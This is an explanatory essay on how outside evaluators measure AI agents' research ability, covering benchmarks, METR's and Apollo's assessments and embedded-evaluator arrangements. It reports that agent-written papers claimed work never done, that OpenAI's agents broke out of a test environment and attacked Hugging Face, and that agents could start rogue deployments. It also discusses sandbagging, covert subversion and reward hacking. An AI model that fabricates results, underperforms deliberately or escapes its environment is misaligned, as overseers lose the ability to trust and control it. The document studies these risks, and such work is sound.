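# Third-party evaluations of autonomous AI research: what they would need to show when the work has no answer key

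## What does it mean to measure research that has no answer key?

AI research and development (AI R&D) means building AI systems and making them more capable or safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) breaks it into stages: researchers come up with ideas, decide which to pursue, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. AI companies now give part of it to their own systems and intend to give them much more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

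The systems that do this work are agents, AI models that take many steps on their own, using tools such as a terminal, a browser and other models. A language model by itself only turns text into text, so developers wrap it in software called a scaffold, which gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again.

It is hard to measure how good agents are at research because an open research question has no known answer to grade their work against. Most tests of AI, such as arithmetic tests, avoid this difficulty because they come with the right answers.

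Measuring research that has no answer key is hardest for third-party evaluators, organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that test AI systems they neither built nor sell. Their measurements matter because several companies' safety policies call for stronger precautions once a system can do enough AI research, and because many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do that research themselves. A company that measures its own system has a conflict of interest, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might omit weak results or report them selectively.

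### Two research tasks

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in training a small language model quickly. On its optimiser track, contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. Contestants may change the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's weights based on its errors), the schedules, the starting values and some other settings.

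*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, a company that supplies computing power and software for AI training, describes 153 runs in which agents using 18 different models worked on this contest. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds that it could not change. A frozen script then accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a threshold that a recipe had roughly one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. Nobody had to read the agent's code or follow its reasoning to establish this result.

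Such a score measures a model and its scaffold together. The model Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's own scaffold and 2,974 in another, kimi-code. Prime Intellect warns that results vary a good deal between runs, so the 44-step difference may be chance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the research question from a paper that was not yet public. The paper was about the personas of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour that affect, among other things, how readily a model cheats in training. The question was whether an experimenter can break a persona down into traits, measure them, and control them as positions in a structured "trait space", by changing the model's weights. The agent had to deliver a method for shifting chosen traits, evidence on whether the traits are independent and can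 combine, and at least one test of whether a shift affects some behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

It is hard to see what a scoring script would count here. It could check that the code runs, but not whether the agent had picked sensible traits, or whether its measure of verbosity, for example, tracks verbosity or only a change of topic. Nor could it reward a particular result, because a well-supported "no" would answer the question as well as a "yes". Kirgis and colleagues argue that much of AI research is like this, in that a researcher has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and recognise when an approach has failed and it is time to start over, all without a fixed metric as a guide.

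The speedrun is a verifiable task, meaning that a program or a fixed test can score its result, while the personas question is a non-verifiable task, whose result only informed judgement or later events can assess. The two differ in whether the evaluator has ground truth available, meaning a standard that everyone concerned accepts as correct and that the evaluator can use to check a result or a judge.

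### Degrees of checkability

The two-way split is convenient but crude. The essay *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares it to sorting all birds into ravens and non-ravens. For research, it helps to ask what an evaluator would have to do, and how long they would have to wait, to find out whether a result was good.

At one end of the range, the evaluator can score the result directly. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run in parallel, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The nanoGPT speedrun has most of these properties, but checking is slow because each claim takes eight training runs. Its ground truth is the measured loss, though what counts as an impressive loss changes over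 time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an earlier experiment from May in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 took the record at 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. By the time of the larger experiment, that mark was well behind the human record.

Other questions have a definite answer that is expensive to get. One is whether an optimiser that wins on a model of 124 million parameters also helps a model a thousand times larger. Training the large model with and without it would largely settle this, at great expense. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that speedrun methods do carry over. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to verify. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* would separate tasks with expensive checks from the other hard cases, and expects AI to automate them much sooner.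 The separation seems right for measurement, because anyone with the budget can replicate the work and find the ground truth.

An evaluator without the budget needs a stand-in, and the usual one is the work of someone trustworthy. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) shows how this works. For some steps of the pipeline, such as tracking an animal's body, the researchers had labelled data. There an agent passed if

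score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist),

where both scores come from comparison with the labels and ε is a small tolerance. For other steps, such as comparing groups statistically, no labels existed, and the scientist's own solution became the reference: the agent passed if none of its outputs differed from the scientist's by more than ε. The change is larger than it looks. With labels, an agent can beat the scientist. Without them, an agent that finds a better analysis fails for having departed from the reference.

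Even a reference solution would be of little use for the personas question, since two good papers on it might share neither methods nor findings. Evaluators rely on experts instead, who can either review the finished paper or set the conditions for success beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues asked the original paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, and used their verdict in place of ground truth. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and wrote down the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. About half of the problems are exploratory, such as finding where a simulation method breaks down, and the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question. An AI judge then checked each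 submission against the conditions. Nine agents produced 135 papers, and none met every condition.

A paper that fails these conditions has failed by the scientist's own standard, but one that met them all might still be dull, or wrong in some way the scientist had not foreseen. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, mostly because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that the records contradicted. Catching these problems takes careful reading of log files more than scientific judgment. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, relies on similar material. The judge may consult a sealed answer for some tasks, but has only internal evidence for the open-ended ones. A contradiction between paper and log is enough to reject the paper, but agreement between them doesn't show that the research was any good.

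The last kind of judgement can only be made through later research, such as whether the question was worth asking and whether the method opened a line of work or closed one. Lee and colleagues faced this problem when they chose their starting papers. For papers from 2024 or earlier, they could use citation counts, which ranged from 32 to 428. The counts for the 2026 papers ranged from zero to six and were uninformative, so they relied on the judgement of the scientist involved that the work was worth building on. An evaluator who wants an answer this year always has to rely on an expert's forecast in the same way.

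One project can contain all of these degrees. In the personas study, anyone can quickly check whether the training code runs. With some effort, another team could repeat the training on a different model and see whether the same traits shift. It takes people who know the field to judge whether the traits were well chosen. The usefulness of "trait space" as a way to think about language models will depend on who takes it up.

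A task's place on this scale can also change. Wei points out that work done in advance can make checking easier, as when someone writes an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a programming problem. The conditions in *Into the Unknown* serve the same purpose, but they mean that the scientist has already chosen the direction, which is a large part of research. The personas experiment also leaves this part untested, since the researchers wrote the question. Chan and colleagues similarly find that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and seldom test the generation and ranking of ideas.

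Wei argues that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because a check that can grade a test can also supply the reward in training. If so, agents will be best at the tasks that evaluators find easiest to score. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) is consistent with this: agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker elsewhere. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks, including METR's, consist of well-defined, easily checked tasks. The essay *benchmarking real work* calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and argues that long software projects contain more fuzziness than the tests sample. A high score on a verifiable task is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would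 do the rest of research, and probably overstates it.

### Four claims about automated research

Even a perfect judge of research would leave a second confusion in place. People who say that AI is "automating AI research" may mean any of the following:

1. The system can do a research step, such as debugging an experiment or tuning an optimiser.
2. The system can carry a whole project, from question to defensible answer, without help.
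3. The system did a stated share of the research at some real company.
4. Research now goes faster because of the system.

The personas experiment, extended a little, shows how each claim can be true while the next is false. The agent did all the engineering the project needed, so it could certainly do research steps, but reviewers rejected what it wrote, so it could not carry the project. Suppose next year's agent writes a paper that the same reviewers accept. The company that owns it might still have people do its real projects, out of caution or habit, and then the claim that AI does half of its research would be false. Or suppose the company does hand over half of its projects. If every project waits in a queue for the same computers, or if researchers use the time they gained to check the agents' papers, the company learns nothing sooner than before.

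A company need not follow this order. Better tools for single steps could speed up research a great deal even if no agent ever finishes a project alone, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that the open-ended skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. That claim is about pace, and it can be true regardless of how the model would handle the personas question.

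Claims about AI's share of the work need a unit. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates half of Google's new code. Writing code is only one part of designing and running experiments, and the figure doesn't measure who had the ideas or read the results. AI's share could be quite different at the same company in the same month if it were measured in researchers' hours or in decisions about what to try next.

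The claims also differ in who can test them. An outsider with access to a model can give it a research step or a whole project and examine the result. But the evidence for how much of a company's research the model did, and whether it made that research faster, is inside the company, in its staff's time, its computing budget and its internal records. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found no mention of OpenAI's several weeks in the 81-page document that OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share the more sensitive of these figures with a small group, such as outside auditors or government officials, without publishing them.

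## Who evaluates AI research ability from outside the companies, and what have they planned?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has tested models from outside the companies and examined evidence inside them. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023.

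### From testing models to examining companies

METR's first evaluation, in March 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was first interested in autonomy, such as whether a model could acquire resources or copy itself without a person directing each step. That December it offered a bounty for hard agent tasks and asked the public for ideas, detailed specifications and tested implementations. By May 2024 it was hiring engineers for a project on AI R&D, and it later published RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that a program can score.

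METR lists 15 evaluations in which it gave a model a task and looked at the result. The last one listed is of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR evaluated before Anthropic released the model. METR published a summary of that evaluation on 22 September 2026. Twelve of the evaluations were partnerships with the developer, whose cooperation METR needed. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download.

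Even this early access can come too late for a model that does research. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before public release does not manage risk adequately, because a model can be dangerous before its release. A company can use a model for its own research as soon as training ends. A test timed to the launch will miss that period, and will miss the model entirely if the company never releases it.

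METR began to assess companies with a pilot covering four weeks from mid-February 2026, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information on how they used them. METR wanted to know whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

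To reach that conclusion, METR had to estimate what the agents could do. It drew on six benchmarks, the companies' own accounts and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR believes the pilot shows that an outsider can assess a company at regular intervals, which it considers much more promising than assessing single models at launch. Regular assessment would also work well for checking claims about AI's share of a company's research or the pace of that research, since both can change between launches.

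METR's next large project, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), directly addressed the question of pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic had not released several of the models behind the speed-up. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

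### What METR has money for

METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three workstreams (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It planned to use some of this money to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human help. The money also has to cover risk assessments, incident investigations, and studies of autonomous capabilities and monitoring systems, so only part of it will go towards measuring AI research ability.

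The tracking project therefore has funding, and METR's research notes from 2026 suggest how it might proceed. In one, METR staff sorted the contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun into human and agent work. In another, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR's own staff working with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the time the agent saved them.

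The latest note, from 30 November, describes a pilot experiment on uplift, the gain that people get from using AI. METR randomly assigned participants to a newer or an older Claude model and gave each eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Random assignment avoids a weakness of surveys, in which people have to guess how they would have done without the tool. But the speed of a script is very easy to verify. The other notes also track things that can be counted, such as records, discoveries and minutes, and it is not yet clear how METR would track the parts of research that can't be.

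The older tests are also becoming harder to use. METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June, but the result depended heavily on METR's decisions about how to treat the runs. METR has said it needs longer tasks. These are slow to build, and if a program can score them, they still don't test work that has no answer key.

METR may lack staff more than money. Business Standard reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR had struggled to hire enough researchers, and METR's website lists only 25 technical staff. The shortage matters because reading what agents have done takes a lot of time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"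 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, later extended to six.

The three had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator with many agent-written research papers would also have to choose between having people read a few carefully and having AI agents read many less reliably.

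METR is fairly independent of the companies by the standards of the field, though not completely. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free model access that the companies provide. It also has a stake in the rules it helps to check, because it prototyped the idea that developers should scale their safeguards to measured capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea.

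METR gets some of its support from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body for AI safety and security research, partners with METR and funds it. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Neither relationship requires a company to give METR access.

### Apollo Research and CRUX

Apollo Research specialises in whether models deceive people or underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Its newest project is an assessment at OpenAI, where a team of six will work for four months. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will test:

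- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims affect any measurement of how much research the models can do, particularly where no answer key exists, even though none of them is about that ability. If the agent in the personas experiment had deliberately written a poor paper when it could have written a good one, the reviewers would still have rejected it, and the evaluator would have recorded a lack of ability. An agent might also do competent work except for one bad step, such as quietly leaving out a control experiment. In the speedrun, a bad step mostly hurts the agent's own score, but in an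 open-ended project it may only change the conclusion, and a reviewer who doesn't know the right conclusion has little reason to look for the bad step.

An evaluation in Apollo's style could address this by giving an agent the same research question under different conditions, for example with and without a hint that a strong result would bring stricter controls. If the papers were worse with the hint, the evaluator would have reason to distrust the low scores. The evaluator could also compare the agent's written reasoning with the paper it submitted. The OpenAI agreement does not provide for either check, and others would still have to judge the quality of the research.

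CRUX, the academic group behind the personas experiment, comes closer to grading research as research. Its study covered only five runs on two papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) attributes the small sample to the choice of graders. They were the papers' original authors, and few people have their expertise because it came from months of work on the same questions. CRUX has announced a follow-up with newer models and more papers. This would enlarge the sample, but each paper needs authors willing to share an unpublished question and then grade someone else's answer to it.

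CRUX also disclosed its own expectations, which matters when the verdict depends on judgement. Twelve coauthors made forecasts before the runs, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The paper also describes the team's prior views, including public doubts about imminent recursive self-improvement. Readers who suspect that a sceptical team designed the test for agents to fail can at least check what the team predicted.

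Outside evaluators can do this kind of work without inside access as long as the models are publicly available for purchase, but they can't test the unreleased models that were speeding up research at Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that independent evaluators work inside AI laboratories with access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to it. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

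Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's own criteria call for independence from the developer and give shares and funding as examples of what an evaluator should not have. As a paid business partner, Accenture does not seem to meet those criteria.

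The arrangement with METR, from October, looks much closer to the pledge. Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's assessments and may ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material it had to cut and whether it thought the cuts were justified.

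METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has provided the access, but METR's assessments under the new terms have only been promised.

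The November assessment of research pace was done under an older, separate agreement, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. In a statement defending the redactions, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His concern about other developers has some merit, since the most informative evidence on automated research may well be a description of how to do it. It isn't clear whether the narrower categories in the new arrangement would have let METR publish more of that evidence.

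OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms below come from thezvi's account, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when its attempts succeed.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Length and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; two public reports |
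| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

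These projects are backed by contracts, not just a pledge, and they give outsiders material that public testers never see, including training checkpoints and records of flagged behaviour. But the outsiders still see far less than an employee can. thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack, where much of the company's daily discussion presumably takes place, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI selects the staff members Apollo can talk to and may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why that conversation was happening at all, given Altman's pledge.

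There is also a security argument for OpenAI's position. An embedded evaluator holds secrets that competitors and spies would like to have, and small nonprofits are easier to break into than large companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a reason to make evaluators work on the company's machines, as METR's team at Anthropic does, but a weaker reason to let the company pick the interviewees.

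The more basic problem is that none of the four assessments measures how much of OpenAI's research its models do or how much they speed it up. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. The publication rules would also hinder a study of research ability. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can say so. METR's assessment at Anthropic relied partly on interviews and informal staff polls. In a similar assessment under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could block publication of much of that evidence by declining to confirm it.

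### The accord and the law

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September and committed to independent external auditors. OpenAI presents its November agreements partly as a way of keeping that commitment. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". Tom's Guide observes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

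Only legislation can take that control away from the companies. In Illinois, annual audits are due to begin in 2028. A guide by METR staff for employees of AI companies explains the state's SB 315, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice.

An auditor of safety controls might have to measure research ability even if not asked to. If a company's policy requires certain precautions once its AI systems can do enough research, the auditor can't check compliance without knowing whether the systems have reached that point. The auditor can accept the company's own answer or test it. Testing it would require a method for judging research that can't be scored automatically, and people qualified to use that method.

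## What do automatically scored research tasks show, and what do they miss?

In an automatically scored research task, an evaluator asks an agent to improve a program or model on a chosen metric, such as training time or accuracy, within a set amount of time and computing power. The agent can usually measure its own progress, but the evaluator computes the final score with code or test questions that the agent can't alter and often can't see. Otherwise the agent could raise the score without improving anything, which is called reward hacking. The evaluator then compares the result with what people achieved on the same problem, because few readers would know how much work it takes to cut training time by, say, 10%.

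RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is an early example, with a human baseline of 71 attempts by experts. In a later note on comparing agents and people by cost, METR (2026) recalls that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR's explanation is that agents may be able to find only some kinds of improvement. They would find those quickly, and further spending would add little, so running an agent twice wouldn't double the gain.

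Agents can now work for days, so a human baseline of a few hours no longer reveals much about them. METR notes that most benchmarks of AI R&D have no human baseline, or one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work. It also thinks agents may solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve an algorithm that specialists have already tuned heavily. Evaluators have therefore turned to public contests such as the nanoGPT speedrun, where people have competed for years and left a record of each improvement.

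### Agents on the nanoGPT speedrun

In Prime Intellect's experiment, Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%, and the older GPT-5.5 8.1%. Each run had eight high-end GPUs, and Fable 5's best run took almost nine days. Agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they paid too much attention to other contestants' submissions, so this time Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet.

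Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models ran better experiments. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly exaggerated estimate of how much the loss varies by chance, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation itself. In 42 runs the agent also discovered that the same recipe gives slightly different losses even with the same random seed, because GPUs are not fully deterministic. This same-seed variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences without using more compute.

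Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or attributed failures caused by their own bugs to the idea they were testing. Opus 5 retried a setting that had not helped before, this time with a changed recipe, and set a new record. The score therefore reflects a good deal of experimental skill, even though the scoring script checks only the loss.

It is not precise enough to rank models that are close together. Two runs of the same model end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and at that point Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps. Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days in total, while Opus 5's lasted 2.9. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the published figures describe better-than-typical runs.

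METR's own agents worked on the version of the contest that counts seconds instead of steps, starting from the 78th record. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR re-ran their final programs, they were no faster than the starting program. The agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real speed-ups, though METR calls the overall improvement modest.

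### What kind of progress wins a speedrun?

In April, METR (2026) examined 77 records that 36 contributors had set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a METR researcher sorted the ideas behind the records into four levels:

- Shallow ideas include tuning a setting or upgrading a library.
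- Moderate ideas adapt a known technique in a way that takes expertise.
- Deep ideas are new, or bring in something from another field in a non-obvious way.
- Breakthroughs are new research that others adopt widely.

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Speed-ups multiply, so this leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for all deeper ideas. One contributor gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released library.

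METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the speedrun and that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. The contest scored Muon only by the minutes it saved on a tiny model. When the record was set, nobody could have told from that score how useful Muon would be to developers of much larger models.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and found that each adapted or imported an existing technique. One of the agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. A random handful of recent human records would look much the same, so METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. It also doesn't know how closely people directed these agents or how many of their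 attempts failed.

An agent with only shallow ideas could still contribute a lot if most of the available gains are shallow. Whether they are may depend on how much work people have already done. Nearly all of the first 20 records applied or adapted techniques published elsewhere, and only one, Muon, was an invention. A third of the later records were inventions. As contestants use up the known techniques, more of the remaining gains depend on new ideas, and Prime Intellect's agents produced very few of those.

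### Training a model to follow instructions

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to post-train a model. Each agent received one of four small base models and one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, coding, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correctly formed commands to other software). It got no starter code or training data, but it could search the internet and use any method. An AI judge checked for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and runs that failed received the base model's score.

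The overall score is a weighted average in which benchmark *i* has a weight proportional to

1 / (official score*ᵢ* − base score*ᵢ*),

where the official score belongs to the version of the model that its own developer post-trained. Benchmarks on which even the developers gained little therefore count for more.

The base models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap. Much of that gain was possible without training. Base models often give a correct answer in the wrong format, and they scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples. The agent's lead of about five points over that score comes entirely from function calling, where its models scored 75.9%, compared with 1.7% for base models shown examples. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the agent's training did no better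 than the worked examples.

Agents beat the official versions in three cases. In the largest win, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. Google had a much harder job, because its version had to be good at many things at once, while the agent could sacrifice other abilities to raise its score on one benchmark.

The scaffold also mattered a lot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold but only 7.7% in an open-source one, barely above the base models. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and spent its time improving the data and settings. Only agents running Claude models added a reinforcement learning stage, and they did so only sometimes. Rank and colleagues expect agents to need such methods, or new ones, to catch up with the official versions.

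These results date from March 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. Several groups have also raised scores on PostTrainBench by giving agents a more structured workflow. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) generates post-training tasks in bulk so that developers can train models on the agents' attempts. A model trained this way may really be better at post-training, but a high score would be weaker evidence that it can handle a research problem it has never practised.

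### Agents on alignment research

The boldest claims that agents outperform human researchers come from two studies of alignment research connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme. One is about a strong model that has to learn a task from the imperfect answers of a weaker model. Researchers use this arrangement as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR), a measure defined in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), shows how well the strong model has learned:

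PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for better ways to train the strong model. According to The Decoder, they used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and all nine shared a forum and had access to a server that evaluated their work. Two human researchers had already spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

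The agents put in far more hours than the people did. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112. But the search cost about $18,000, so a company could easily afford to repeat it on other problems with a good metric.

It is less clear that the agents found something useful. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production", meaning outside the experiment. People had also chosen the problem and the metric. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the true question is when AI systems will be able to propose their own research directions effectively. He regards setting the direction as the only meaningful role that people played in the study.

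In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether agents could reduce ten known problems that public benchmarks already measured. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The agents had to propose training methods and data that improved several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in audits of the model's behaviour over longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks make the result more convincing, because a method that merely exploited the original benchmarks would probably have failed them.

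The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. But the researchers had one attempt, while the agents could keep experimenting, and the comparison included only the agents' strongest methods. The result doesn't show how the researchers would have done with several weeks and the same feedback as the agents.

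Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started without them. The paper suggests from this that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be right for these ten problems, but the benchmarks were themselves a very detailed form of guidance.

The paper's current title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure. Anthropic says the audits are only proxies for bad behaviour in real use, and it has not tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

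### Can a result pass the test and still be unusable?

Software engineering offers a useful comparison because maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to accept proposed changes to the code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from such projects and counts a problem as solved if an agent's change passes a set of tests. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by recent agents. A change can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or break something the tests don't cover.

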